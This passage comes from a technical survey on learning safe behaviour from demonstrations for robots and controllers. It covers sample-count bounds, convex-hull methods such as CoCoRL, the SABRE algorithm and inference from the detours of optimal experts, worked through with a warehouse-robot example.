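This is the probability of fewer than k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the box, it lowers the count from 351 runs to 153 for d = 2, and from about 2,400 to about 550 for d = 10. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey of controllers designed from data, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) group PAC and scenario-based guarantees into one of three families. Guarantees in the other two rely on limits to how abruptly a system's behaviour can change, or on structural properties such as monotonicity.

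Even fewer demonstrations are needed if an average guarantee is enough. Among N + 1 runs, at most 2d can have a lowest or highest value that no other run matches, so the probability that the newest run is one of them is at most 2d/(N + 1). This bound falls to 5% at N = 79 for d = 2 and at N = 399 for d = 10.

### How the count grows with the class

The VC dimension measures the complexity of a class. It is the largest number of points that the class's members can split in every possible way. For rectangles it is 4. If four points form a diamond, a rectangle can enclose any subset of them and exclude the rest. This is impossible with five points, because any rectangle containing the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of boxes is 2d.

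Boxes are also intersection-closed, which means that the overlap of two boxes is itself a box. Lists of conditions that must all hold have the same property. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and is safe only if certain unknown ones are on. The closure requires every switch that was on in all the recordings to be on, so a recording that shows a switch off removes the requirement for that switch. An argument like the one for slabs gives (20/ε) ln(20/δ) recordings, the same 2,400 as for a box in ten dimensions.

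Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proves a bound for every intersection-closed class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the closure of N independent samples wrongly forbids at most

(21·VC + 16 ln(3/δ)) / N.

The number of samples therefore grows like (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε. Earlier general bounds had an additional logarithmic factor. Hanneke removes it by noting that new samples can only shrink the wrongly forbidden region. Later samples that fall into the region left over from the first half of the data are fresh samples of that region, so they help shrink it further. In the worst case, no learning rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it also receives examples labelled unsafe.

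For boxes with ε = δ = 0.05, the different arguments give these numbers of runs:

| Argument | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Records (5% on average) | 79 | 399 |
| Scenario approach | 153 | about 550 |
| Slabs | 351 | about 2,400 |
| Hanneke's general bound | about 3,000 | about 9,700 |

The general bound must hold for every intersection-closed class, so its constants are large. It shows how the number of demonstrations needed grows, but a designer deciding how many to record should use a count calculated for their specific class.

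Treating each run as one sample also raises the VC dimension of some classes, because a run is safe only if all H of its states are safe. The VC dimension grows by at most a factor of order log H, and for boxes it does not grow.

### Half-planes and unknown obstacles

Safe examples can be enough even when a class is not intersection-closed. Ben-David and colleagues trace the exact condition to a 1989 thesis by Gereb-Graus: a class is learnable from safe examples alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension. "Learnable" here means that a PAC guarantee covers the total probability of wrongly allowed and wrongly forbidden states, whatever the distribution of states. The learner outputs the closure. If a class fails the condition, its closure is still safe, but no number of demonstrations fixed in advance makes it useful under every distribution.

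If the floor is safe on one side of an unmarked straight line, the possible constraints are half-planes, which have a VC dimension of only 3. Their finite intersections have infinite VC dimension because they include convex polygons with any number of sides, and a polygon with its corners at any chosen points on a circle leaves out all the other points on it. The closure of the recorded positions, meaning the intersection of all half-planes that contain them, is their convex hull. If the operator stops only at random points on a circular track, every new stop falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, however many there are. If the stops are instead spread evenly at random over a square, the hull of 1,000 of them leaves out only about 2% of the square on average.

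Free space around one unknown box is a worse case, even though the VC dimension is only 4. As in the warehouse, any unrecorded point might lie in a box small enough to miss every recorded point, so the closure contains only the recorded points.

Guessing that such small obstacles don't exist can be harmful even if the guess is wrong at only one point. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) considers a line on which the points from 1/4 to 3/4 are safe, except for one forbidden point b at a random position between them. A learner that samples the line at random will almost surely never see b. Wrongly allowing b adds nothing to the usual measure of error, because a single point has probability zero. It matters here because the points outside the safe stretch represent agents that move to a point the learner allows, and in the worst case they all move to b. In this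 setting, every learner has an expected error of at least 25%.

A robot's planner behaves much like these agents, because it searches for the allowed route with the highest reward. If a wrongly allowed cell offers a shortcut, every planned route may go through it, but the robot can often drive around a wrongly forbidden cell. Attias and colleagues conclude that such movement favours conservative learners. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, show that a learner that allows only the recorded safe points can succeed for any class, if the agents can move a fixed distance in any direction and the data cover the space well enough for them to reach a recorded point.

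### Obstacles of a known minimum width

The learner can't generalise when the constraint is an unknown box, because the box may be small enough to miss every demonstration. It can generalise if the designer knows that every obstacle is at least w wide in each direction. For example, on a grid with obstacles at least two cells wide, recordings along the whole of columns 1 and 3 prove column 2 safe, because no obstacle fits between them.

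In a workspace with side L and d dimensions, about (L/w)^d boxes of width w fit side by side. Each might be the obstacle until a recording enters it, so ruling out every box takes at least that many recorded positions. On a floor of 10 × 10 metres with obstacles at least 1 metre wide, that is 100 positions. The same ratio of L to w gives 1,000 positions in three dimensions and a million in the six joint angles of a robot arm.

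We can find a sufficient count by dividing the workspace into cells of side w/2. Any box at least w wide contains a whole cell. If every cell near a point contains a recorded position, no obstacle can cover that point, so it belongs to the closure. Once every cell of free space contains a recorded position, the closure includes everything more than w away from the real obstacle. Smaller cells would narrow this margin but need more data.

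There are M = (2L/w)^d cells. If the recorded positions are independent and spread evenly, the coverage formula from the state-by-state count gives N ≥ M ln(M/δ). With δ = 0.05, the 10-metre floor has 400 cells and needs about 3,600 positions by this formula, while the three-dimensional version has 8,000 cells and needs about 96,000. Each run covers many positions, so the number of runs can be much smaller. If each run enters any given cell of the floor with probability at least 5%, about 180 runs are enough.

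These counts depend on even coverage, since a known width does not make the class learnable under every distribution. Suppose all recorded positions lie on a diagonal line from the top left to the bottom right of the floor. For any unrecorded point on that line, the obstacle could be a wide square with its lower left corner at that point, because such a square touches the line nowhere else. No unrecorded point on the line therefore enters the closure, however many positions the operator records.

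If the obstacles fill whole cells of a known grid with spacing w, this problem disappears, because one recorded position shows that its entire cell is safe. The missing-mass bounds then apply with (L/w)^d as the number of states, however uneven the coverage is. Dividing the warehouse into 10 × 10 cells already assumed this.

### Learners that allow slightly too much

If the closure is too small to be useful, a designer may prefer a learner that sometimes allows an unsafe state. Recent results show that such learners exist for more classes, but with a different kind of guarantee.

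The question goes back to Natarajan, who in 1987 studied learners that must output a member of the class and never wrongly allow a point. As Sharma and Sun state his result, such a learner exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite and every set of labelled examples has a smallest member of the class that fits it. Natarajan conjectured that allowing some of these errors would not make more classes learnable if the output must still belong to the class. Ben-David and colleagues disprove this with a class whose safe sets are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i ≥ 3. After many examples containing only 1 and 2, with both present, the closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. Their learner adds a third state chosen at random from a long list. If the list has 1,000 entries, the learner adds any particular forbidden state with probability at most 1/1,000, so the expected wrongly allowed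 mass is also at most 1/1,000 under any fixed distribution.

This is not conservative for a planner, because the output always allows one unproven state, which is almost always forbidden, and the robot will pass through that state if the best route does. The general condition that Ben-David and colleagues prove also lets the output include unproven states. Besides finite VC dimension, it requires that for every sample the learner can choose from a list of class members that fit the sample, with no point outside the closure belonging to too large a fraction of them. The length of the list may depend on the tolerated fraction but not on the sample. They also study stable learners, which keep their output when new examples agree with it. Among learners that must output a member of the class, stable ones exist only if the class contains every closure and has finite VC dimension. In that case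 the learner can output the closure, which never allows a forbidden state.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, relax the problem differently, by also giving the learner unlabelled samples from a reference distribution. For a warehouse, these might be random positions on the floor plan. They assume that any region that is rare under the reference distribution is also rare under the true distribution of safe and unsafe states. The learner looks for a member of the class that contains nearly all the safe examples and as few reference samples as possible. It repeats this about 1/ε times, each time on the part of the space that the previous round may have got wrong, and outputs the intersection of the results. Under the simplest form of the assumption, every class with finite VC dimension, including half-planes and floors with one unknown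 box, becomes learnable from about VC/ε² safe examples.

Lee and colleagues bound the total error, so an output that satisfies the guarantee may contain unsafe states. If ε = 0.05 and the true distribution is uniform over the floor, the learner may wrongly allow an entire obstacle that covers 4% of the area. These learners need more data to reduce this risk, whereas a planner that stays inside the closure avoids it with any amount of data.

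### Unsafe runs among the demonstrations

Like the planner that never leaves the recorded cells, the closure relies on every demonstration being safe. Even if only 0.1% of runs are unsafe, the probability that 1,000 independent runs are all safe is 37%. Generalising also makes a single unsafe run more damaging. If the machine's true limit is 100 °C and one run reaches 130 °C, the closure allows every temperature up to 130 °C, at any pressure in the recorded range. A planner that doesn't generalise would allow only the unsafe readings from that run.

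Collecting fewer runs is a partial remedy. The chance that all the runs are safe is 70% with the 351 runs of the slab argument and 86% with the 153 runs of the scenario approach. Reviewing the recordings helps more. If reviewers catch nine out of ten unsafe runs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 of the remaining runs are all safe.

The learner can also tolerate up to r unsafe runs, for a fixed r. It leaves out each group of r runs in turn, computes the closure of the rest, and allows only the states that lie in all of these closures. If at most r runs are unsafe, at least one group contains all of them, and the closure of the runs outside that group lies inside F, so the allowed states do too. For a box, this means ignoring, for each quantity, the r runs with the highest values and the r runs with the lowest.

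This protection requires more data. For d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the slab argument with r = 4 needs about 900 runs instead of 351. If 0.1% of runs are unsafe, the probability that more than four of the 900 are unsafe is about 0.2%, so the safety guarantee holds with probability about 99.8% rather than with certainty, and only if the designer has not underestimated the rate of unsafe runs.

Sharma and Sun analyse random errors in safe and unsafe labels, so an example labelled safe may be unsafe. They construct optimal learners for safe sets with a straight boundary, provided the noise is bounded and the data follow a sufficiently regular distribution. But these learners also train on examples labelled unsafe, which an expert's demonstrations do not contain.

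### What unsafe labels add

An unsafe label rules out candidate constraints that safe examples can't. Suppose the operator drives up column 3 of the warehouse and then along the top row, and the designer assumes that the forbidden cells form a single rectangle. The run proves only the 19 cells it covers safe. A supervisor then labels the cell at column 5, row 5 unsafe. The obstacle has to include that cell, so it can't extend to columns 1 or 2 without crossing column 3, which the run has shown to be safe. The label therefore proves 18 more cells safe.

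Knowing that one position is unsafe also helps with half-planes. Any point hidden from that position behind the convex hull of the safe positions must be safe. An unsafe half-plane containing both points would also contain the line between them, which crosses the hull, where every point is safe.

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) turn this into an algorithm called SABRE. The agent explores its environment and, between episodes, may ask a person whether a given action would be safe in a state it has already visited. It can therefore obtain an unsafe label without taking the action. The guarantee has four assumptions:

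- The agent has a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, with high probability, and follows only permitted policies while it learns.
- The true safety rule belongs to a known class, and the agent starts with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still.
- A limited number of safe policies together visit every region about as often as any other safe policy could.
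- The region where candidate rules disagree shrinks in proportion as the candidates get closer to the true rule. The technical name for this proportion is the disagreement coefficient.

SABRE at first ignores the task's reward and instead rewards the agent for reaching states where the remaining candidate rules disagree about some action. During this exploration, the agent uses only policies that every remaining candidate considers safe. The person labels the disputed actions in the states the agent reached, which eliminates candidates and makes more policies available. After H rounds, the algorithm looks for the best policy for the task among those it has proven safe.

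If the class is correct and the starting policy is safe, the agent is certain to take no unsafe action during training or afterwards, because it never leaves the proven set. Its performance is guaranteed only with probability 1 − δ to come within ε of the best safe policy's. The number of labels grows with the VC dimension and H², but only logarithmically with 1/ε, while the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. The episode bound is far too large to be practical. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, it grows like H⁸|S|⁴|A|/ε², which is more than 10²¹ for 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.05.

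Labels do not help with every class under every distribution. On the circular track, every stop is safe, so the person labels every stop "safe" and the agent learns no more than it would from demonstrations. The fourth assumption excludes such cases. Bennett and colleagues note that the assumption holds for straight boundaries when the distribution of states has a bounded density.

SABRE was tested in a small simulated environment with 4 actions, 5 steps and 21 hidden states, and the experiment was repeated five times. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm without safety constraints reached a similar final reward but took many unsafe actions while learning.

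## Limits on total cost: combining demonstrated policies

When a constraint limits the expected total cost, only a policy as a whole can be safe or unsafe. For example, if a rule allows warehouse robots to pass close to workers occasionally, no single close pass breaks it. The learner therefore has to generalise from safe policies to other policies.

Lindner and colleagues do this with Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The algorithm starts from k demonstrated policies that all respect the same limits but may pursue different rewards, which the learner doesn't know. Most other methods need more information. For example, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) requires a known reward and demonstrators who come close to maximising it. CoCoRL also avoids searching for the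 smallest set of constraints that explains the data, which *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes as intractable except by greedy shortcuts.

### Policies as points

The designer first chooses d features, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state-action pair. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it collects on average:

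f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Episodes have no fixed end here, so each total cost lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights φⱼ for the j-th limit. The policy's expected total cost is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π). In an environment with finitely many states and actions, this assumption excludes no cost function, because the designer can use one feature for each state-action pair. The feature expectations are then the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each pair.

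For a small example, take γ = 0.95, so that no total can exceed 20, and two features. One equals 1 whenever the robot drives fast, and the other equals 1 whenever it is close to a worker. Operators demonstrate three policies:

| Policy | Fast steps | Close steps |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait in the charging bay | 0 | 0 |
| B: drive fast, far from people | 12 | 0 |
| C: work among people, sometimes fast | 4 | 4 |

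The true rule, which the learner doesn't know, limits the total cost to 4, where each fast step costs 1/3 and each close step costs 2/3. It also allows at most 4 close steps. If x is the number of fast steps and y is the number of close steps, the rule is x + 2y ≤ 12 and y ≤ 4.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each episode and follows B or C for the whole episode. On average it takes 8 fast and 2 close steps, and each of its costs lies halfway between those of B and C. If neither policy exceeds a limit, the average can't exceed it either. The same holds for any number of policies and any weights λᵢ that add up to 1:

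Jⱼ(mixture) = Σ λᵢ Jⱼ(πᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The mixtures of A, B and C fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (4, 4), which is their convex hull, the counterpart of the closure in the space of policies. Since costs depend only on a policy's feature expectations, any policy whose feature expectations lie in the triangle is safe, even if it looks nothing like the demonstrations. For example, a new delivery route that averages 5 fast steps and 1 close step has the same expected cost as following A in 5/12 of episodes, B in 4/12 and C in 3/12.

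Under a limit on total cost, the robot must choose one demonstrated policy before the episode and keep to it. Under a hard constraint, two demonstrated routes that cross at one cell give four safe routes, because the robot can switch between them at the crossing. Switching may not be safe when the limit is on total cost. Suppose each route costs 3, and the first incurs all of its cost before the crossing while the second incurs all of its cost after it. A robot that starts on the first route and finishes on the second incurs a total cost of 6.

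### Planning inside the hull

A convex hull of finitely many points is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For the triangle, these are y ≥ 0, y ≤ x and x + 2y ≤ 12. CoCoRL computes the list with the standard Quickhull algorithm, treats each inequality as a cost limit, and passes the resulting CMDP, with the new reward, to an ordinary solver. The number of inferred limits can differ from the number of real ones. In the example, only x + 2y ≤ 12 is real. The inequality y ≤ x appears because nobody demonstrated a policy that is often close to people and rarely fast.

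If the demonstrations lie on a line or plane within the feature space, the implementation computes the hull within that line or plane. To keep the list of inequalities short, it adds demonstrations one at a time, always taking the one farthest from the current hull, and stops when the remaining ones are all close to it.

How useful the hull is depends on the new reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, its maximum over the hull is at a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. Suppose the new reward adds 3 for each close step and subtracts 1 for each fast step. C scores 8, the highest score inside the triangle, while the best safe policy, with no fast steps and 4 close ones, would score 12. The convergence theorems assume rewards of this kind, so under their assumptions CoCoRL never beats the best demonstrated policy in the environment of the demonstrations.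 When the reward also depends on something the safety features leave out, such as which shelf the robot serves, the planner can find new routes as long as their totals fall inside the triangle.

### What no learner can certify

Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set that is certain to be safe. For any policy outside it, some costs and rewards would make that policy unsafe while making every demonstrated policy safe and optimal. Because the hull is convex, a straight boundary can always separate it from a policy outside it, and the true limit might run along that boundary. Assuming that the demonstrations are optimal doesn't alone rule this out, because all safe policies would be optimal if the demonstrators' rewards were the same for every action.

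In the example, the policy with no fast steps and 4 close ones lies beyond the line y = x. It would be unsafe if the real rule required at least as many fast steps as close ones. That would be a strange rule for a warehouse, and a designer who can exclude it can certify more policies. If fast and close steps can never reduce a cost, then any policy with no more of either than some point in the hull is also safe. Under this assumption, B and C alone are enough to prove that every policy in the true safe set is safe.

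### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

Inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores the limits and looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, does not always capture the constraint. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some environments, every reward found this way also makes unsafe policies optimal.

For example, suppose the robot can take a shortcut past the workers, which has a reward and a cost of 1, or a detour, which has neither. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the best safe policy takes the shortcut in 10% of episodes. This mixture can be optimal without a limit only if the inferred rewards for the two routes are equal, since otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the route with the higher reward. But then always taking the shortcut is also optimal, and its expected cost is 1, ten times the limit.

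Adding a shortcut penalty to a known reward can account for the demonstrations on one task at best. Operators take the shortcut in 10% of episodes on both ordinary and urgent jobs. If the shortcut is worth 1 on an ordinary job, this 10% mixture is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 1. If it is worth 10 on an urgent job, the penalty has to be 10, so no single penalty works for both jobs. The problem arises because the limit allows some cost. If the limit were zero, any penalty larger than the rewards from the shortcut would work for both.

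The proof concerns rewards and penalties, so it doesn't rule out inferring a constraint and its limit by related techniques. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extends inverse reinforcement learning to search for constraints that hold across tasks, such as a rule that a kitchen robot must never break a plate.

### How many policies for good performance

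With exact feature expectations, the hull is safe for any k, and more policies only improve performance. To say by how much, Lindner and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' tasks and the robot's future tasks come from the same distribution, and that each demonstrator is optimal for their task. With f for the greatest possible number of corners of the true safe set, the probability that the robot loses any reward compared with the best safe policy is at most δ when

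k ≥ log(δ/f) / log(1 − δ/f).

The argument is the missing-mass argument with corners in place of states:

1. An optimal demonstrator's policy sits at a corner. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random task has its optimum at corner i.
2. The robot loses reward only if its new task has a corner that none of the k demonstrations reached. For corner i, this has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
3. If pᵢ is at most δ/f, so is this product. If pᵢ is larger, the product is below (1 − δ/f)ᵏ, which has fallen to δ/f by the time k reaches the bound.
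4. There are at most f corners, so the total is at most δ.

This δ covers the luck of the demonstrations and of the new task together, so the theorem gives an average guarantee.

In the warehouse example, the true safe set has four corners, so f = 4. With δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 349 policies. Fewer are enough, because the product in step 2 is at most 1/(ek) for any pᵢ (e is about 2.718). Summing this bound over the corners shows that k ≥ f/(eδ) is enough, which is 30 policies here.

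The number of corners grows quickly with the number of limits, n, and the number of features, d. It is on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With ten features, doubling the number of limits multiplies the number of corners by about 32, and every two additional features multiply it by about n. Here n includes limits set by the environment. The warehouse rule has only two limits, but its safe set has four corners because the numbers of fast and close steps can't fall below zero.

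For d = 10 and n = 20, n^⌊d/2⌋ is 3.2 million, and the theorem requires about 1.15 billion policies. That figure is so large mostly because the theorem uses n^⌊d/2⌋, which is only an order of growth, as the number of corners. McMullen's upper bound theorem of 1970, which Lindner and colleagues cite as the tighter bound, gives the exact maximum, which is 4,004 corners for a bounded region with 20 flat sides in ten dimensions.

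| Safe set | Corners f | Policies by the theorem | Policies by f/(eδ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse example | 4 | 349 | 30 |
| Four features with one cap each | 16 | 1,843 | 118 |
| d = 10, n = 20, exact maximum | 4,004 | about 904,000 | about 29,500 |
| d = 10, n = 20, order of growth | 3.2 million | about 1.15 billion | about 23.5 million |

Even the smallest figure for ten features is far beyond what most designers could collect.

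### Demonstrators who are only nearly optimal

Few operators are exactly optimal. Lindner and colleagues also consider Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who choose a safe policy with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected reward. A parameter β sets how strongly they prefer better policies. At β = 0 they pick a safe policy at random, and for very large β they are nearly optimal. The theorem for this case requires

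k ≥ log(δ/f) / log(1 − e^(−βd/(1−γ))).

This count can't be right, because at β = 0 the logarithm in the denominator is minus infinity, so the formula requires no demonstrations from people who choose at random. The proof treats a probability density as a probability. When the possible policies form a continuum, a demonstrator's policy is almost never exactly at a corner, so some loss remains after any finite number of demonstrations.

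The loss still shrinks towards zero as k grows, because every neighbourhood of every corner has some chance of containing a demonstration, but the speed depends heavily on d. Suppose the safe set is a square and demonstrators choose points in it uniformly. A demonstration falls within 10% of a given corner, in both features, with probability 1%. By the coverage formula, about 440 policies are needed to put at least one that close to each of the four corners with probability 95%. In a ten-dimensional box, which has 1,024 corners, the probability of a demonstration falling that close to a given corner is 10⁻¹⁰, and about 99 billion policies are needed.

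### How many recordings per policy

All these counts assume exact feature expectations. If the learner estimates them by averaging over m recordings of each of the k policies, the total number of demonstrations is N = km, and safety depends on the data. If the recordings of C happen to average 4.6 close steps instead of 4, the hull extends to 4.6 and includes unsafe policies.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a sufficient number of recordings:

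1. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so the cost of a recording lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).
2. The average of m independent recordings exceeds the true expected cost by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²(1−γ)²).
3. With n limits and k policies, there are nk averages that could go wrong. The chance that any of them does is at most δ when

m ≥ ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

4. If none does, every estimated corner costs at most ξⱼ + ε, and so does every mixture of corners.

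This gives 958 recordings per policy for the three demonstrated policies and two limits, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1 (5% of the highest possible cost).

The corresponding theorem by Lindner and colleagues requires more than d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)) recordings. It has d/(1 − γ) where the derivation above has 1/(1 − γ)², so it gives only 96 for the same example. The proof in Appendix A.4 of the paper does not support this smaller number. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which depends on the square of the most each recording can move the average. Here one recording can move it by at most d/((1 − γ)m), but the printed result omits the square. With the square restored, the same steps give d²/(1 − γ)², or about 3,830 recordings in the example. The factor d² is unnecessary because no step costs more than 1, and removing it brings the count back to 958.

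The printed count is too small whenever d is less than 1/(1 − γ). For example, suppose a policy either stays close to workers for the whole episode or avoids them completely, each with probability one half, depending on where it starts. Its cost is 20 or 0, with an average of 10, and the limit is 10. After 96 recordings, there is about an 18% chance that the estimate is too high by more than 1, although the theorem puts that chance below 5%.

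The number of recordings per policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies and limits, but the total is still large. With 349 policies, each needs about 1,900 recordings, or about 666,000 altogether. With 30 policies, the total is about 42,500.

The learner also has to decide which recordings came from the same policy. If it groups two safe operators together by mistake, the average estimates a mixture of their policies, which is also safe, so the mistake only makes the hull smaller. Grouping recordings by what happened in them is dangerous. If an operator drives close to workers in one run out of ten, and the learner groups those runs separately, it will infer that driving close to workers in every run is safe.

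### The guaranteed hull

Even with enough recordings, a policy planned in the estimated hull may exceed a limit by up to ε. Lindner and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, the guaranteed hull. The learner draws a confidence region around each estimated point and keeps only the policies that would lie in the hull for every possible position of the true points within those regions. If each region contains its true point, no policy in the guaranteed hull exceeds a limit. As the number of recordings grows, the regions shrink and the guaranteed hull approaches the ordinary one.

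In the warehouse example, about 4,400 recordings of each policy are enough to estimate both of its feature expectations to within 0.5, with 95% confidence that the estimates for all three policies are this accurate. If the estimates equal the true values, the guaranteed hull is a smaller triangle with 44% of the original area. With an error margin of 1 instead of 0.5, its share falls to 11%, and with a margin of 1.5 the hull is empty. Policies B and C are safe but lie outside the guaranteed hull, because their feature expectations are known only approximately. Lindner and colleagues note that this hull can be overly cautious in practice and takes more computation.

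### Experiments on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells, which give a reward, and 10 limited cells, which have a cap on how often the agent may visit them. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. In one setting, the environment and the distribution of rewards were the same as in the demonstrations. In another, the goal cells were in different places. In a third, the demonstrations came from a grid where moves always succeeded, but the agent had to plan in one where some moves were random.

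"Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards" compares CoCoRL with three ways of using inverse reinforcement learning. The first infers a reward for each demonstration and adds their average to the new reward. The second infers a separate reward for each demonstration and a penalty shared by all of them. The third, unlike CoCoRL, is given the demonstrators' rewards and infers only the shared penalty.

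CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits in all three settings and approached the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. The alternatives often violated the limits. In an earlier version of the experiments, which Lindner and colleagues ran on 3 × 3 grids, the alternative with known rewards earned a high reward but remained unsafe as demonstrations were added. The other two started unsafe and became safe with more demonstrations, but earned poor rewards.

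The driving experiments used a simulated four-way intersection with other cars. The synthetic demonstrations came from a controller optimised for various destinations and driving styles under fixed limits. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL's policies earned high rewards. They stayed safe when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns but the task was to drive straight on, and when the other drivers were defensive in the demonstrations but aggressive in the test. The alternative with known rewards mostly avoided crashes, which also lowered its reward, but it ignored speed limits and distances to other cars when they conflicted with the reward. It broke the limits more often on a new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

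The safety record at the intersection depends partly on a fallback. With few demonstrations, the hull is small, and the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then used a default controller that stands still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. Whenever the optimiser found a policy inside the hull, that policy was safe. There were only five random seeds. All the demonstrations were safe by construction, so neither experiment tested what happens when a demonstrated policy exceeds a limit.

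### Why the bound asks for so much more

The bound is not useful on the 10 × 10 grid, because five actions in each of 100 cells make 500 features, so the number of corners is of order n²⁵⁰. At the intersection, the hull uses only four safety features with four limits. If each limit caps one feature, the safe set is a box with 16 corners. The theorem then requires 1,843 policies, but the sharper formula requires 118, fewer than the roughly 200 that the experiment used.

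The bound also covers the worst distribution of tasks, in which every corner is the optimum often enough to matter but rarely enough to be missing from the data. In the grid experiments, rewards varied little between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the tasks probably shared a few corners that a small number of demonstrations could cover. A robot that will face more varied tasks may need more demonstrations.

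Finally, the theorem counts any loss of reward as a failure, however small, while the experiments measure average reward. A robot that misses the best corner can often use a neighbouring one that is almost as good, and so score close to optimal in the experiments even though it fails by the theorem's standard.

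## Inferring what is forbidden from what an optimal expert declined

CoCoRL keeps a policy safe even when the learner doesn't know what the demonstrators wanted to achieve. If the learner does know, and can also assume that the demonstrators are good at their jobs, it can infer more from each recording. When an efficient operator passes up a shorter route, a learner that knows the whole reward can conclude that the shorter route breaks the rule, because nothing else would explain the choice.

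The job in the earlier examples, from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one, provides no such evidence. A shortest route takes 18 moves whether it goes through the forbidden block or around it, so no number of runs would show the operator declining a shortcut. The choice between equally short routes can still be informative if the operator makes it at random, and the likelihood method of Scobee and Sastry relies on this.

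A job with the block in the way is more useful. Suppose the robot has to get from column 2, row 5 to column 9, row 5. The direct route takes 7 moves. The operator instead moves right one cell, down to row 3, along it to column 8, back up to row 5 and right to the goal, which takes 11 moves. If the operator always takes a shortest permitted route, every route of fewer than 11 moves must enter at least one forbidden cell.

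### What one detour proves

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, turn this inference into an algorithm:

1. For each demonstration, sample trajectories that have the same start and goal, respect the known limits of the machine, and cost less than the demonstration. ("Cost" here means whatever the demonstrator minimises, such as path length.)
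2. Label each sampled trajectory as containing at least one unsafe state, without saying which.
3. Find the constraints in the designer's class that allow every recorded state and forbid at least one state on each sampled trajectory.
4. If all these constraints allow a state, it is guaranteed safe. If all of them forbid it, it is guaranteed unsafe. Otherwise it stays undecided.

The sampler starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of control sequences, moves a random distance without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. This requires a simulator of the machine but not its equations. Sections of a demonstration are useful too, because a section of an optimal run is usually optimal between its own endpoints, and a shorter trajectory contains fewer states that might be forbidden. For step 4, the learner uses an integer-programming solver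 to search for a consistent constraint that forbids the state in question. If none exists, the state is safe.

Suppose the designer assumes that the forbidden cells form one rectangle. Fifty rectangles are consistent with the 11-move run, and all of them lie within columns 4 to 7 and rows 4 to 10, so the other 72 cells are safe. Without the optimality assumption, the same run would prove only that the 12 cells it visits are safe. If the operator gives a second demonstration of the same job by passing above the block, which also takes 11 moves, only ten rectangles remain and the guaranteed safe set grows to 88 cells, which is the entire true safe set.

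These two runs don't prove any particular cell forbidden, because a wall in column 4 alone explains them as well as a wall in column 7 alone. In a third run, the operator travels from column 5, row 3 to column 5, row 7 by going around the left side in 8 moves. Routes through column 4 or column 6 would take only 6, so the rectangle must include columns 4 through 6, which proves nine cells forbidden. The block's three cells in column 7 remain undecided, since a route through them would also take 8 moves.

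The proof of safety is the same as for the closure, because the true constraint is one of those that fit the data. If the sampler misses some of the trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstration, more constraints fit and the learner can prove less, but what it proves is still true. A planner that stays inside the guaranteed safe set is therefore safe at any N if the class contains the true constraint and the operator is optimal.

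In experiments, Chou and colleagues recovered a six-dimensional box of permitted positions and angles for a robot arm from only seven synthetic demonstrations, and a three-dimensional limit on a quadrotor's rotation speeds from two. The slab argument for random runs would require about 1,300 demonstrations for a six-dimensional box with ε = δ = 0.05. An optimal demonstrator often reaches the limits, so a single run can reveal several sides of the box, whereas a random run rarely comes close to any of them. However, Chou and colleagues deliberately chose informative demonstrations, and the method needed more when they repeated a two-dimensional example with random ones. Their guarantees cover what the learner may conclude from the data it has, but not how much data it needs to reach a useful conclusion.

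### Obstacles that no good path touches

Suppose the warehouse floor has a second forbidden area, the single cell in the top-left corner, where a charging cable lies. No efficient run between two other cells needs to pass through that corner. For example, a robot going from column 1, row 9 to column 2, row 10 can pass through the corner or through column 2, row 9, and both routes take two moves. The operator therefore never gives up a shorter route because of the cable, and no number of optimal demonstrations will reveal it.

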